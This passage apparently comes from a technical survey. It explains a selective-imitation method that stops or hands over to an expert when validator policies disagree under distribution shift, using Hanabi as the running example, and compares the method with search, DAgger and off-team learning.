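Goel and colleagues ask whether a learner can learn to recognize when its demonstrations no longer show what to do. The learner moves from a training environment to a new one, where its actions can have different effects. It has m recordings of an expert in the training environment and n recordings of the same expert in the new one, but the n recordings show only the situations, not the expert's actions. For a Hanabi player, changing partners is a change of environment in this sense.

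The method keeps every available policy that reproduces all the expert's recorded moves. It picks one to act and a small group of the others as validators. It follows the acting policy until a validator would choose a different move, then stops.

The two rules for the doomed 2 show why this can work. They agree on every recorded game but disagree as soon as the partner hints the useless 2. If the program follows the rule of always playing the card and uses the other rule as a validator, this disagreement makes it stop before it loses the game.

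The program doesn't know which of the remaining policies is the expert's, so it uses the recordings from the new environment to choose validators that would work for any of them. Leaving out a small term for approximate computation, the theorem for deterministic policies gives two limits that hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

share of training games in which the program stops ≤ Z / m

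extra cost before stopping ≤ C × (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n)

C is the highest possible cost of a game, and η is a tolerance that the designer chooses. Z is about (2k/η + 1) ln|Π| + ln(5/δ), where |Π| is the number of available policies and k is log₂(5/δ), rounded up. A smaller η requires more validators, which increases Z. The limits hold no matter how much the new environment differs from the old one, and they don't depend directly on the length of the game.

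The theorem assumes that the expert always makes the same move in the same situation and that the available policies include the expert's. Goel and colleagues also prove weaker results without these assumptions. The limits are too loose to be useful for large networks. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has ln|Π| of about 22 million, far more than the 235,000 Hanabi games that Hu and colleagues used for cloning.

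In experiments with a practical version, the program handed control to the expert when it stopped. Goel and colleagues measured how far this closed the gap between the cloned policy and the expert in the new environment.

| Task | Gap closed | Training-environment games with a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | 61% | 3.5% |
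| Walking robot | 51% | 1.6% |

These are good results from only 30 demonstrations per task, but they include the expert's play after the handover. On every task except Pendulum, a simpler rule that stopped when enough cloned policies disagreed did about as well. Validators also have to be able to disagree in the new situations. On the walking task, ordinary clones closed 16% of the gap, while validators trained to disagree with the acting policy in those situations closed 51%.

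Stopping did not help when dangerous situations looked familiar, or when the expert took over too late. When the walking robot was shoved only once, at the start, it gained nothing from stopping because the later situations looked normal. In one version of Space Invaders, handing over to the expert late did worse than never stopping.

#### When a move is compulsory

A Hanabi player cannot stop in the middle of a game. The program could hand its seat to a human expert, but one would have to be available throughout the game. A more practical option is to stop playing cards and only discard or give hints. These moves cannot lose a life, though the partner's plays still can.

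How much a team loses by refusing to play cards depends on its score. Suppose a team that carries on finishes with 20 points if it survives and zero if it collapses, while a team whose program refuses keeps its current score. At 18 points, refusing is better if the chance of collapse is above 10%, but at three points that chance must be above 85%. The theorem leaves out the points lost by refusing, because it compares performance only up to the moment of stopping. It also doesn't limit how often the program stops in the new environment, so an unusual partner could make it stop in nearly every game.

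The program could instead refuse only the current play and return to normal on the next turn, or switch to a policy that relies on the literal content of hints. Either would lose fewer points after a false alarm.

The theorem also requires recordings of the expert playing with the new kind of partner, which is awkward in Hanabi. A Hanabi history already includes the players' moves, so researchers who had such recordings could simply use them for cloning.

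Human players also disagree too often for a program to stop at the first disagreement. For experts who vary their moves, Goel and colleagues keep a running total, over the whole game, of the differences between the validators' move probabilities and the acting policy's. The program stops when the total passes a limit. In Space Invaders this closed 68% of the gap, while counting how often the most likely moves differed closed 4%.

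### How the alternatives compare with search

| Method | Simulator | Expert | Computation per move | A history nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | During play | None beyond the original human games | Thousands of simulated games | Can detect an immediately fatal play if the beliefs are good enough |
| DAgger | For training games | Labels in every round | One network evaluation | Relies on what the network learned from similar histories |
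| Off-belief and off-team learning | During training | None, though games from likely partners help | One network evaluation | Relies on broader training |
| Selective imitation | None | Recordings in both environments and someone to take over | One evaluation per validator, plus the policy's own | Stops if a validator disagrees |

A search that runs 5,000 rollouts of 16 steps needs about 80,000 network evaluations for one move, while the trained policies need one. Developing those policies beforehand takes expert time or long training runs.

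Search has the clearest advantage in histories that nobody foresaw, because it applies the rules to the actual position. It can reject the doomed 2 even if no training game contained anything similar. But it can still fail with the misread green hint, because the error is in the belief that search uses. Training on labels from games with that kind of partner could prevent this mistake, and so could a policy that uses only the hint's literal meaning. A validator would help only if it interpreted the hint differently from the acting policy.

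### Combining them with search

Search can serve as the expert in DAgger. In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planner that could simulate the game exactly. A Hanabi search could label the histories that a cloned policy reaches, including those that follow the policy's blunders. At the speed of Learned Belief Search, about 1.5 seconds per decision, 20,000 labels would take roughly eight hours of computer time.

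The search should not use the hidden cards to choose these labels. If it did, some labels would be plays that the learner's observations don't justify. Even without that mistake, the new policy would inherit any errors in the search's beliefs and partner model.

Cui and colleagues' off-team learning could improve those beliefs because it trains a belief network on histories from other players. The researchers used the network to train policies but did not test it in a search during play.

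The program could also use disagreement between cloned policies to decide when to search, or how far to trust its anchor. It might follow its policy on ordinary turns and search only when the clones disagree or the team has one life left. It could also lower λ on those turns, which would make the search more tolerant of a misread hint. This would save computation and keep most moves close to human play. However, clones trained on the same games may all make the same mistake, so the program should search before any risky play with one life left, even if the clones agree.
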